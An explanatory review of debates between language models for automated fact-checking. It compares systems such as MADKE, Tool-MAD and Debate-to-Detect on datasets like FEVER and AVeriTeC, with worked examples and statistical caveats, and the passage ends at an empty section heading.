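# Retrieved evidence and structured guidance in language-model debates for fact-checking

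## What is a fact-checking debate between language models?

In a fact-checking debate, two or more language models argue over whether a factual claim is true in order to reach a verdict. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and argue a case. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. The debaters may be copies of one model or different models. Each reads what the others have written and replies, for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. In many designs, another model, called the judge, then gives the verdict. Researchers use debate in the hope that one model will catch another's errors.

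In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate between language models, the earliest from 2023. They found no accepted definition, so they proposed their own, which requires the models to discuss the same task and to be able to put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single model that reconsiders its own answer, and a chain of models that each do a different part of the job and pass the result along. Debates that meet the definition still vary a great deal in design. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen design decisions behind any debate, and they warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when papers leave those decisions unstated.

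An experimenter can steer a debate by giving the debaters evidence from outside the model or by structuring the debate. A guided debate has assigned sides, set stages, role descriptions, rules of evidence or a specially trained judge. In an unguided debate, the models have no outside evidence or added structure and only take turns reading and answering one another.

### From claim to verdict

Automated fact-checking follows roughly the same order as a journalist's work. The system receives a claim, searches the web or a fixed collection of documents, and keeps the passages that look relevant. A model then reads the claim alongside those passages and gives a verdict with a written justification. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into two stages, evidence retrieval and claim verification. The debate takes place in the second stage, where it replaces the single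 model that would otherwise read the evidence.

There are up to four possible verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". "Not enough evidence" means that the collected passages do not settle the matter, so a true claim can receive this verdict after a poor search. "Conflicting evidence" means that sources disagree, and some datasets extend it to cherry-picking, where a claim rests on a misleading selection of facts. Some studies drop these last two, the neutral verdicts, and ask only for true or false, which makes the task easier and less like real fact-checking.

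HerO is a fact-checking system in which a single model, trained for the task, reasons step by step and gives the verdict. Among its published results, He and colleagues found a mistaken verdict on the claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. HerO's search returned an outdated source that put the urban share at 36% in 2008 and a more recent one that put it at 52%. The model relied on the 2008 figure, overlooked the newer one and refuted the claim. Both sources could be right, since a country can urbanise that much in the years between them. The word "current" in the claim and the dates of the sources determine which figure applies.

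### Hallucination and retrieval

A language model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that is false or that its sources do not support. Models are prone to this because they learn to produce likely text from training material that may be inaccurate. Readers cannot identify a hallucination by its wording, since an invented date reads the same as one learned in training.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system uses the question or claim to search for passages, then adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers. The model can then draw on facts newer than its training data, and a reader can check the answer against the passages. Faithfulness measures the share of statements in an answer that the supplied evidence supports.

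RAG does not guarantee a correct verdict, however. In the Nigeria case, the search retrieved a source containing the figure the model needed, 36%, but the model failed to use it. Even a justification built on that figure could have been faithful to the source and still led to the wrong verdict.

Newer chatbots still make such errors. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about the claims it was investigating, shortly before it published each article. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. Most concerned pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated image of Earth that several models attributed to the Artemis II space mission. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publication, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check and corrected their answers about the image, but two other Gemini models still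 called it real.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface, which differs from the consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The count also doesn't include the total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated from it, and fact-checkers had already picked out the claims as worth investigating.

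A separate Full Fact project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is closer to the Nigeria problem. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more positive. It describes 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, which the chatbots handled "surprisingly well". The three tests used different questions and models, so their results do not contradict one another. Together they suggest that current systems get much right but still fail on particular claims, often with no outward sign.

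### Datasets and scores

Researchers test fact-checking systems on datasets of claims for which people have already recorded the correct verdict. One such dataset is FEVER, for which annotators wrote short claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The evidence is also Wikipedia text. FEVEROUS also uses Wikipedia but adds tables, so a system may have to combine a sentence with a number from a table. The claims in FAVIQ are based on answers to questions that people had typed into a search engine. Many of those questions are ambiguous, which leads to false claims containing natural mistakes, such as confusing the year a film was shot with the year it was released.

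AVeriTeC is the most realistic of the four datasets. Its English-language claims come from 50 fact-checking organisations, and it uses all four verdicts. Each claim comes with a set of web pages, gathered through Google Search, that mixes useful evidence with distracting material. He et al. say it avoids two faults of earlier datasets such as FEVER: evidence that gives the answer away and evidence insufficient to justify the verdict.

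A model can score very differently on the same claims depending on what evidence it reads, so results under one condition are a poor guide to results under another. Experiments with gold evidence, which human fact-checkers recorded for the claim, test how well a system reasons when the search has been perfect. Experiments with retrieved evidence test search and reasoning together, whose combined result is what a real user would get. Some experiments provide no evidence, to measure what the model can do from memory.

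Accuracy, the share of claims given the correct verdict, is the simplest score. It can make a system look better than it is when one verdict is much more common than the others. If 70 of 100 claims are false, a program that always answers "refuted" reaches 70%. Many papers therefore also report an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the system is right when it gives a verdict) with recall (how many of the claims that deserve that verdict receive it). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

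AVeriTeC also has its own score, which credits a correct verdict only if the system found adequate evidence. The retrieved text must score at least 0.25 against the gold evidence on METEOR, which measures how closely the wording of two texts matches. The AVeriTeC score therefore equals accuracy when the system is given gold evidence and is always zero when it has no evidence. Matching words is a crude test of evidence, since a good source that phrases the point differently may score below the threshold.

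Sample size also matters. An accuracy of 75% on 500 claims has a 95% margin of error of almost four points in either direction. A difference of a point or two between two systems on a set of that size may be due to chance alone, unless the researchers compared them claim by claim or repeated the runs.

### The vote

An alternative to debate that takes less computation is to ask one model the same question several times and use its most common answer. This method is called self-consistency, or simply the vote. It works because a model's answers vary from run to run.

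How much voting helps depends on how often the model is right and on whether its errors are independent. If each run gives the correct verdict with probability *p*, and the runs err independently, the majority of three runs is correct with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Voting therefore raises accuracy from 0.7 to about 0.78 for a model with *p* = 0.7, but lowers it from 0.4 to about 0.35 for a weaker model with *p* = 0.4. Real runs of one model are not independent, because they share the same training and usually the same evidence. If something about the 2008 source drew the model's attention in one run, it will probably do so in the others, and all three could easily refute the Nigeria claim.

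In a debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question and then exchange arguments. A fair test has to check whether the exchange helps more than collecting the extra answers alone.

### Two protocols from 2023

Most later designs build on two papers from May 2023. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used copies of a single model without assigning them sides. Each copy first answers the question alone. The program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response, repeating this step for as many rounds as the experimenter wants. Because of the expense, the main experiments used three copies of the then-current ChatGPT and two rounds.

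One example in the paper is an arithmetic problem about a treasure chest, and the correct answer is 595 gems. One copy of the model starts with 225 and the other with 595. After the first copy is given the second's solution, it recalculates and gets 560. In the next round, it expresses agreement with the second copy and gives 595 without recalculating. The final answer is correct, but the first copy seems to have adopted it from the second rather than worked it out.

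Du and colleagues reported gains on every task they tried. On grade-school mathematics, debate reached 85.0%, against 77.0% for a single answer and 81.0% for a vote, but the reported margins of 3.5 to 4.2 points make the lead over the vote uncertain. On arithmetic, the lead over the vote was much larger, 81.8% against 69.0%. To test factual accuracy, they had the model write short biographies of 524 computer scientists and compared them with reference biographies. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 73.8% with debate. They attribute part of this effect to copies of the model tending to disagree on facts it is unsure about, and then dropping those facts from the answer. They did not compare debate with a vote on this task, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the debate itself.

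The copies were also "agreeable", perhaps because training on human feedback rewards agreement. Prompts that made a copy less likely to abandon its own solution led to longer debates and better final answers. The copies nearly always converged, though the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argued that once a model is confident in an answer, it produces no new ideas when it reviews its own work, even if the answer is wrong. They called this degeneration of thought and built disagreement into the procedure to counter it. An affirmative debater speaks first, and a negative debater is told in its prompt that it disagrees. Both see the whole debate so far. After each round, a judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged and, if so, the debate stops. If the debate reaches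 the round limit first, the judge extracts an answer from the full record.

The first trials of this protocol used ambiguous Chinese sentences to be translated into English and 200 arithmetic questions whose obvious answer is wrong. On the arithmetic, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of that period, scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with debate. The larger GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate. Neither task was fact-checking. The arithmetic questions contain everything needed to answer them, but checking a disputed claim may require a fact, such as a population figure, that none of the debaters has and that they cannot produce by arguing.

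The protocols also differ in who decides the final answer. In Du's protocol, the copies try to agree among themselves, and if they fail, an experimenter can take a vote. In Liang's protocol, the judge decides alone. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that a judge gives the debate a clear end but concentrates the decision in one model, so any bias in the judge, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, directly affects the result.

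### The Nigeria claim in debate

Human fact-checkers argue over verdicts too. At PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, a panel reviews a colleague's assessment in a "star chamber" session and looks for flaws in the handling of the evidence. DebateCV, a system built by He and colleagues, is modelled on these sessions and draws on Lucas Graves's study of the newsroom. However, members of a human panel bring different knowledge and can look things up, while copies of one model share the same memory and can't consult other sources unless the design allows for a search.

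In a hypothetical debate over the Nigeria claim without guidance, two copies recall the older figure of 36% and one recalls 52%. Each then receives the others' answers and a request to update its own, with no requirement to give a year or a source. The third copy switches to 36% because the other two agree on it. The debate ends with a unanimous "refuted", and an outsider can't distinguish this agreement from one reached by finding a real mistake. Experimenters have measured real failures of this kind.

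A designer could intervene at several points. A search before the debate would give every debater both sources, with their dates. This may not be enough, because HerO's model had the newer source and didn't use it. Assigning sides would help, since a debater that has to defend the claim needs the 52% figure and is likely to bring it up, although its opponent will argue just as hard for the 36% figure. Requiring a source and year for every figure would make the conflict between "2008" and the word "current" explicit. The judge can still reach the wrong verdict at the end. If it sees two figures from respectable sources and calls the evidence conflicting, the claim gets a neutral verdict even though the debate has brought out everything needed to support it.

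## How does retrieved evidence enter a debate, and how much does it help?

A fact-checking system can search for evidence before or during a debate. If it searches beforehand, the debaters argue over a fixed collection of passages, and the exchange can only change how they interpret them. If it searches during the debate, an opponent's argument can lead to a new query. Suppose the first search on the Nigeria claim had returned only the source from 2008. Debaters limited to that source could produce the newer figure only from memory, but if the system searched in every round, a debater whose opponent objected to the old date could look for a more recent source.

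MADKE searches once, before the debate, while Tool-MAD searches again in every round. Both systems have published prompts and were tested on FEVER, so readers can follow each step and ask what the evidence contributed.

### MADKE: one search before the debate

Wang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning in Multi-Agent Debates*, describe unguided debates failing when a debater keeps defending a wrong answer or gives up a right one. They attribute both failures largely to missing knowledge, and their system supplies debaters with retrieved knowledge. They first called the system MADRA and renamed it MADKE in the 2024 revision.

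The program starts by searching a January 2021 copy of Wikipedia for the ten passages closest in meaning to the question or claim. It also takes five results from Google, keeping only their short descriptions because full pages are long and contain a lot of irrelevant text. All debaters share this pool of fifteen items, which stays the same throughout the debate.

Each debater then chooses its own evidence, so two copies of one model can argue from different passages. Before it answers, a debater receives the numbered pool and an instruction to return the numbers of up to three items that would help. If it finds nothing useful, it returns a "not found" marker and answers from memory. It chooses again in every round, so it can change its evidence after reading its opponent's answer.

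The debaters speak in two stages. In the simultaneous stage, each debater answers alone. In the orderly stage, they speak one after another. Each debater's prompt in this stage contains its chosen evidence, its earlier answer and the other debaters' answers, and the debater may update its answer or keep it.

After each round, a judge checks whether the answers agree and ends the debate if they do. Wang and colleagues added this step because a long debate can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The judge is also instructed to check that the answers are correct, but its prompt contains only the question and the answers, so it has no evidence to check them against. Finally, a summariser writes the result and is instructed to add no opinion of its own. Its prompt has no rule for when two debaters still disagree at the round limit.

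In one of the paper's examples, two debaters had to decide whether the band Letters to Cleo or the band Screaming Trees had more members. One reported that the pool gave no number for Screaming Trees, answered from memory and chose the wrong band. The other, using the same pool, selected one passage naming six members of Letters to Cleo and another naming four members of Screaming Trees. The first debater switched to the right answer in the next round. The search had found the relevant passages, but one copy of the model overlooked one of them, much as HerO's model missed the newer figure for Nigeria. The debate corrected the error because the other copy had selected that passage, and if both had overlooked it, they could have agreed on the wrong band.

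### How much of MADKE's gain comes from the evidence?

The revised paper compares debate with a single model that receives retrieved evidence and answers without debating. On 500 FEVER claims with Qwen1.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, unguided debate scored 51.6%, the single model with evidence 66.8% and MADKE 68.6%.

MADKE therefore beats unguided debate by 17 points, but it beats the single model by only 1.8 points, or nine of the 500 claims. That lead would be convincing only if the two systems differed on fewer than about 20 claims, for example if MADKE alone were right on 13 and the single model alone were right on four. They probably differ on many more, because their procedures are so different. With GPT-3.5 and with the smaller Qwen1.5-32B, the single model with evidence beat MADKE.

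Debate over evidence may need a large model, since each debater has to choose from a noisy pool and then weigh an opponent's answer against its own. The results fit that idea, but a nine-claim lead with one model is weak support. MADKE also needs more model calls than the single model, which could answer in one. With two debaters, it makes six calls if they agree in the first round and sixteen if they use all three rounds.

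Wang and colleagues also found that, without evidence, the two 72B debaters ended in agreement on 96.6% of the 500 claims. They agreed on the correct verdict for 61.2% of the claims and on a wrong verdict for 35.4% (177 claims). When the debaters agreed, then, they were right about 63% of the time.

MADKE's protocol was at least 9.6 points ahead of unguided debate before any retrieval, since the debaters already agreed correctly on 61.2% of the claims without evidence. Retrieval can therefore account for at most 7.4 points of the 17-point gap. The split was similar in the first version of the paper, which used GPT-3.5. On FEVER, the protocol without evidence led Du's debate by 6.4 points, and the evidence added another 5.0, for a final score of 66.2%.

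It is unclear which part of the protocol made the difference. The judge ends the debate once the answers match, and each debater is told to maintain its position when confident. Du and colleagues observed debaters giving in, and either rule could limit this.

The GPT-3.5 results also support the idea that debaters cannot supply a missing fact through argument alone. Without evidence, a single answer scored 54.8% on FEVER, a vote scored 56.0% and Du's debate scored 54.8%. Liang's debate, in which the debaters must disagree, scored 48.6%.

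#### Sources, selection and debate size

The choice of source mattered little on FEVER. With GPT-3.5, MADKE scored 65.0% with Wikipedia alone, 64.2% with Google alone and 66.2% with both, so the best and worst settings differed by only ten claims. On FEVEROUS, the same three settings scored 39.0%, 41.0% and 44.2%, so using both sources may help more when a claim draws on tables as well as text.

Larger differences appeared on question-answering datasets. Wikipedia evidence raised the debate's score by 4.2 points on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. For a question that compares the heights of two basketball players, for example, one Google search may return nothing that covers both, while Wikipedia has a passage on each. On Natural Questions, where the questions are usually simpler, Wikipedia evidence lowered the score by 2.0 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to passages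 that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer.

To deal with such passages, the selection step lets debaters choose up to three items of evidence. This raised the score on Natural Questions by 14.2 points with Wikipedia evidence, and on HotpotQA by 11.8 points with Google evidence. On TriviaQA, where Google often returns the answer directly, it added only 1.0 point. The first two gains are much larger than the 1.8 points by which the 72B debate beat a single model on FEVER, although they come from other tasks and an older model. They suggest that filtering the evidence, which a single model can also do, may matter more than arguing about it.

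Longer debates produced more agreement. On TriviaQA, unresolved questions fell from 68 to 25 as the round limit rose, while accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. Adding a third debater left more questions unresolved and slightly lowered accuracy, but results recovered with larger groups.

### Tool-MAD: a new search in every round

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, object that a fixed pool of evidence can't be updated to address arguments that come up later. They also expect any single source to have gaps. Their system therefore gives each of two debaters its own search tool. One searches an index of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web through Tavily, a commercial service. Every search returns three documents. Neither debater is assigned a side.

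The procedure for a claim is as follows:

1. Each debater writes a query based on the claim, retrieves three documents and gives a verdict with reasons. The possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".
2. The program scores each answer for faithfulness to the documents and for relevance to the claim.
3. If the verdicts match and both answers pass both score thresholds, the debate ends with that verdict.
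4. Otherwise, each debater receives its opponent's last answer and its own last query. It keeps the query or writes a new one, retrieves again and gives a new answer, which the program scores.
5. If three rounds pass without an accepted agreement, a judge receives the full record and each debater's average scores, and gives the verdict.

One of the paper's examples is a claim about who owns the newspaper *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian*. The first query, about the newspaper's ownership history, returned only part of the answer. A later query about how two companies, Guardian Media Limited and ANSA McAL, were related returned documents that set out the chain of ownership. The system's final verdict was "supported".

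Another claim concerned the baseball player Mel Ott's career total of runs batted in. The first search found figures for individual seasons, and the verdict was "not enough evidence". A new query for the career total found 1,860. In both cases the first round showed what was missing. A single model could notice the same gap and search again, so the examples illustrate the value of a second query more than that of an opponent.

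#### The faithfulness and relevance scores

Both scores come from RAGAS, an existing method for evaluating retrieval-augmented answers. To measure faithfulness, a language model splits an answer into *k* separate statements and decides whether each one follows from the retrieved documents. If *v*ᵢ is 1 for a statement that follows and 0 for one that doesn't, then

*F* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ) / *k*.

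To measure relevance, a model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. The program converts these questions and the original claim into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computes the cosine similarity between the claim and each question. The similarity is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. The relevance score is the average:

*AR* = (sim(*q*, *q*₁) + sim(*q*, *q*₂) + … + sim(*q*, *q*ₙ)) / *n*,

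where *q* is the claim. An answer needs more than 0.7 for faithfulness and more than 0.8 for relevance. Jeong and colleagues chose these values from the spread of scores. Most relevance scores were above 0.8 anyway, and many faithfulness scores lay between 0.7 and 0.8, so a stricter limit would have prolonged many debates.

Suppose the debater with the Wikipedia index finds only the 2008 source and refutes the Nigeria claim. Its answer contains four statements: that 36% of Nigerians lived in urban areas in 2008, that most lived elsewhere, that 36% is less than 52%, and that 36% is the current share. Only the first three follow from the source, so *F* = 3/4 = 0.75. If the three generated questions have similarities of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, then *AR* = 0.86. The answer passes both tests, even though its verdict depends on the one statement that the source doesn't support. Without the second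 statement, *F* would be 2/3, or about 0.67, and the answer would fail. Because *F* counts every statement equally, adding statements that the source clearly supports can raise it.

If the other debater's web search also returns an old page and that debater refutes the claim with similar scores, the debate ends in the first round with the wrong verdict. If the search returns the newer figure instead, the verdicts differ and both debaters search again.

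In all four datasets, correct answers had higher average scores on both measures than incorrect ones, so the scores carry some information about accuracy.

The text also describes a separate test in each round, but the published pseudocode adds each round's scores to a running total and compares that total with the thresholds. Two rounds with a faithfulness score of 0.4 each would then pass the 0.7 limit together, although neither would pass alone. Jeong and colleagues presumably intended the separate tests.

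### Tool-MAD's results

Jeong and colleagues drew 200 claims at random from each of four datasets and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the dataset's label exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. In ReAct, a single model alternates between reasoning and searching, and here it could search only the Wikipedia index.

| Model and method | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
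|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 62.0 | 37.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 |
| with ReAct | 62.0 | 24.0 | 66.0 | 24.0 |
| with Liang's debate, no evidence | 71.0 | 36.5 | 68.0 | 36.0 |
| with MADKE | 72.0 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 58.5 |
| with Tool-MAD | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 69.5 | 49.0 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| with ReAct | 73.5 | 51.0 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| with Liang's debate, no evidence | 54.0 | 31.5 | 58.5 | 39.5 |
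| with MADKE | 62.5 | 61.0 | 71.5 | 31.0 |
| with Tool-MAD | 74.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 66.5 |

Tool-MAD has the highest score in every column for both models. With GPT-4o-mini, its lead over MADKE is 1.0 point on FEVER, 5.5 on FEVEROUS, 2.0 on FAVIQ and 3.5 on AVeriTeC, or 2, 11, 4 and 7 claims out of 200. The 95% intervals for Tool-MAD's results with that model extend about six points in either direction. Leading on all four datasets is some evidence of an advantage, but most of the leads are too small to mean much individually.

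With Llama, the lead over MADKE is much larger, averaging 17.5 points, but this comparison is less trustworthy. On AVeriTeC, MADKE scored 58.5% with GPT-4o-mini but only 31.0% with Llama, 20 points below Llama alone. Jeong and colleagues attribute MADKE's weakness there to its fixed pool, but that can't explain why MADKE helped GPT-4o-mini so much and hurt Llama so much. Llama may have responded badly to MADKE's prompts.

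The evidence clearly helped on FEVEROUS and AVeriTeC, where a debate without evidence raised GPT-4o-mini's score little or not at all, while both debates with evidence raised it by 25 to 35 points. On FEVER, the debate without evidence scored within two points of Tool-MAD, possibly because GPT-4o-mini had learned many of the relevant Wikipedia facts in training.

Jeong and colleagues also note that Tool-MAD with GPT-4o-mini outscored two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Those models had to answer without documents, and DeepSeek-R1 still came within half a point (one claim) of Tool-MAD on FAVIQ.

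Tool-MAD was also tested on two medical datasets, with the tools replaced by sources such as an index of PubMed articles and OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Tool-MAD scored 77.0%, MADKE 74.0% and Liang's debate 58.0%. On PubMedQA the scores were 29.0%, 21.5% and 22.5%. PubMedQA answers are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would get about a third right, more than any of the three systems did. We can therefore learn little from the ranking on that dataset about how well any of them used the evidence.

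### Which parts of Tool-MAD matter?

The clearest result comes from an experiment in which Jeong and colleagues kept the procedure the same and changed only the debaters' tools:

| Tools of the two debaters | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, none | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| web search, none | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Wikipedia, none | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
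| web search, web search | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Wikipedia, Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Wikipedia, web search | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

Giving one debater the Wikipedia index raised the average by about nine points. Giving the other debater the same index added only two more, but giving it web search instead added almost ten. On FEVEROUS, the score was 40.0% with no tools, 60.5% when both debaters had the same tool and 71.5% when they had different ones. Over all 800 claims, the pair with different tools got 62 more right than the pair with two Wikipedia indexes. That difference is too large to put down to chance, although most of the differences on a single dataset could be due to chance.

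Jeong and colleagues argue that the debate is more productive because different sources give the debaters different perspectives. A simpler possible explanation is that the mixed pair has more evidence. Two debaters that search the same index for the same claim will often retrieve the same three documents, while debaters using different tools can retrieve up to six distinct ones. A single model that read all six might do as well as the mixed pair.

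The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because no single model had both tools or the same number of calls as the debaters. The only single-model system with any tool was ReAct with the Wikipedia index, which was a weak baseline. On FEVEROUS it scored 24.0% with GPT-4o-mini, 13 points below the model with no tools. A pair of debaters in which only one had that index scored 57.5%. Jeong and colleagues explain that ReAct often retrieved irrelevant or incomplete documents. They did not test one search followed by one answer, a setup that matched or beat MADKE on FEVER in the study by Wang and colleagues.

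#### Query rewriting

Tool-MAD's test of query rewriting comes closest to directly comparing retrieval before a debate with retrieval during it. In one version, the debaters searched for the original claim in every round, which was close to searching once because an unchanged index returns the same passages for the same query. Allowing new queries added 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS, 1.0 on AVeriTeC and nothing on FAVIQ. These gains amount to four, five and two claims, or 11 of 800 in total, so rewriting may contribute very little.

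A likely reason is that Tool-MAD does not accumulate evidence. Each new answer uses the documents from the latest search, so a better query can bring in a missing fact but lose a useful earlier document. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a system that adds new passages to a growing pool in each round. Without this step, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points, although its judges agreed with one another more often.

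#### Rounds and score filtering

Jeong and colleagues varied the number of debate rounds in Tool-MAD only on FEVER. Accuracy was lowest after one round, rose until the third and fell slightly in the fourth, so they set the limit at three. They suggest that further rounds encourage speculation or amplify earlier mistakes. Because they chose the limit using FEVER scores, Tool-MAD's result on that dataset may be slightly inflated.

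Jeong and colleagues also tested the score thresholds by comparing Tool-MAD with a version that ignored them and ran every round. Tool-MAD did better with the thresholds on all four datasets. The largest gain was on FAVIQ, at 4.5 points, or nine claims, which they attribute to the dataset's origin in open-ended questions, where answers can easily drift off the point. However, removing the thresholds also removed early stopping, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gains came from the thresholds themselves or from stopping early.

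### What the AVeriTeC result means

With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD scores 62.0% on AVeriTeC, compared with 33.0% for the model without help. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that 61.0% of the development claims and 62.0% of the test claims are refuted. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look false. A program that answered "refuted" every time would do about as well as Tool-MAD with GPT-4o-mini, and only about five points worse than Tool-MAD with Llama.

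This does not mean that Tool-MAD answers "refuted" every time. But a model that often answers "not enough evidence" will score badly on such a dataset and can improve a great deal just by giving a definite verdict more often. Jeong and colleagues observed that Liang's debate tended to answer "not enough evidence" when the debaters lacked information. Separate scores for each verdict, or a macro-F1 score, would show how much of the gain came from distinguishing true claims from false ones.

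AVeriTeC has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence", but Tool-MAD's prompts offer only three verdicts, so the system cannot label these claims correctly. They make up 7.6% of the development set and 6.3% of the test set. Unless Jeong and colleagues left them out of the sample, the best possible score was about 93%.

Jeong and colleagues describe no date limit for Tool-MAD's live web search. The newest claims in the dataset date from 2021, so by the time of the experiment the search could have returned the fact-checkers' published verdicts. The dataset's annotators, by contrast, used a search tool that returned only pages published before the claim, and they could not cite the fact-checking article itself. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is approximate, and estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set still come from fact-checking sites.

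If verdicts had often leaked through web search, it should have been much more useful than Wikipedia on this dataset. In the experiment with different tools, two debaters with web search scored 55.5%, slightly below the 56.5% for two with the Wikipedia index. Leaked verdicts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, though they may have helped with individual claims.

Newer pages can also lower a score. For one claim about the police chief of Fort Myers, Florida, the web search found that the chief had recently died. This pointed to "refuted", but the dataset's older label was "supported". An exact-match score counts "refuted" as an error, even though the debater had more recent information.

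### When should the debaters search?

Tool-MAD makes both debaters search in every round. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared compulsory search with two alternatives. Their system checks a long text by splitting it into single claims. Three debaters with different professional roles, such as news author or scientist, discuss each claim for two rounds, and a majority decides whether it is true or false. Under the optional rule, each debater decides whether to search before speaking in the first round. Under the compulsory rule, all three must search. Under the adaptive rule, search is optional in the first round, and the debate ends there if everyone agrees. Otherwise, all three must search before the second round.

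With GPT-4o as the debaters, the choice of rule made almost no difference overall. Across five datasets of 125 to 631 claims, the average F1 score for identifying false claims was 0.68 under each of the three rules. Results varied more on individual datasets. Compulsory search raised the score from 0.64 to 0.74 on Factcheck-Bench, the largest set, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.67 on BingCheck, which has only 42 false claims.

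The study also included SAFE, an earlier system in which a single model searches for evidence and checks each claim without a debate. Its average for false claims was 0.69, about the same as for the three debates. For true claims it averaged 0.83, against 0.85 for the debate with optional search. This comparison partly addresses the gap in the Tool-MAD experiments, because the single model could also search the web. It gives no sign that the debate made much better use of the evidence.

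Ning and colleagues found that the adaptive rule's errors came mainly from debates in which all three debaters agreed on a wrong answer in the first round. Those debates ended before the compulsory search could correct the answer. MADKE's judge also stops at the first agreement, but by then its debaters have seen the shared pool. Tool-MAD's thresholds can keep such a debate going only if at least one of the wrong answers scores poorly for faithfulness or relevance.

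## How do assigned sides, stages and roles guide the debaters?

If all the debaters start with the same mistake, as sometimes happened in the experiments by Ning and colleagues, nobody objects. An experimenter can make sure someone does by telling one debater to argue that the claim is true and another that it is false. The experimenter can also fix the order of speeches, give each debater an area of expertise, or limit the debate to one part of the claim. For the Nigeria claim, the experimenter could give one debater a demographer's profile and have it defend the 52% figure, then require an opponent to answer this case before making its own. A separate stage could check the year of each source.

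Guidance can be as simple as a change in a prompt's wording. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses two prompts for a debater that has just received the other debaters' answers. The plain prompt instructs it to compare solutions and revise its own if needed. The guided prompt first requires a short note on "the single most important agreement or disagreement that affects correctness". The most elaborate systems imitate a formal debate or a trial, with more than a dozen models in separate roles.

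### Debate-to-Detect: profiles, stages and scores

Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), in *Debate-to-Detect*, built a system, D2D for short, that decides whether a news text is real or fake. It works as follows:

1. A model names the topic of the text in one or two words, such as "health" or "finance".
2. The model writes a professional profile of three or four sentences for each debater. One such profile describes a public health expert with over 15 years of experience.
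3. Four debaters argue that the text is real and four that it is fake. They cannot change sides.
4. The two sides exchange opening statements, rebuttals, a free debate and closing statements. The side arguing "real" always begins, and before each turn the debater receives a compressed summary of the debate so far.
5. In the judgment stage, one judge writes a neutral summary. Five others then score the two sides, each on a single dimension: factuality, source reliability, reasoning quality, clarity or ethics.

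Each of D2D's five judges divides seven points between the sides in whole numbers, for example 5 to 2. The total is 35, an odd number, so the sides can never tie and D2D always returns a definite verdict. It therefore has no verdict for missing or conflicting evidence.

D2D also weights the five dimensions equally, so it can call a text real even when the factuality judge clearly disagrees. For example, the defenders of a false but well-written text might lose 2 to 5 on factuality and 3 to 4 on source reliability, but win 4 to 3 on reasoning, 5 to 2 on clarity and 4 to 3 on ethics. They would win the debate 18 to 17, and D2D would call the text real.

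The scores were further apart in the paper's example, which debated a claim that drinking high-proof liquor prevents COVID-19. The affirmative side offered anecdotes and a misquoted statement by a physician. The negative side answered with the original interview and the World Health Organization's figures on how much ethanol it takes to inactivate a virus. The negative side won 25 to 10 and led even on clarity, by one point.

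D2D has no search tool, so both the misquotation and its correction came from GPT-4o, the model used for every role. The correction helped in this case, but a debater that must win and can't look anything up could also invent an interview, and the judges would have no source to check it against.

### How much do D2D's parts contribute?

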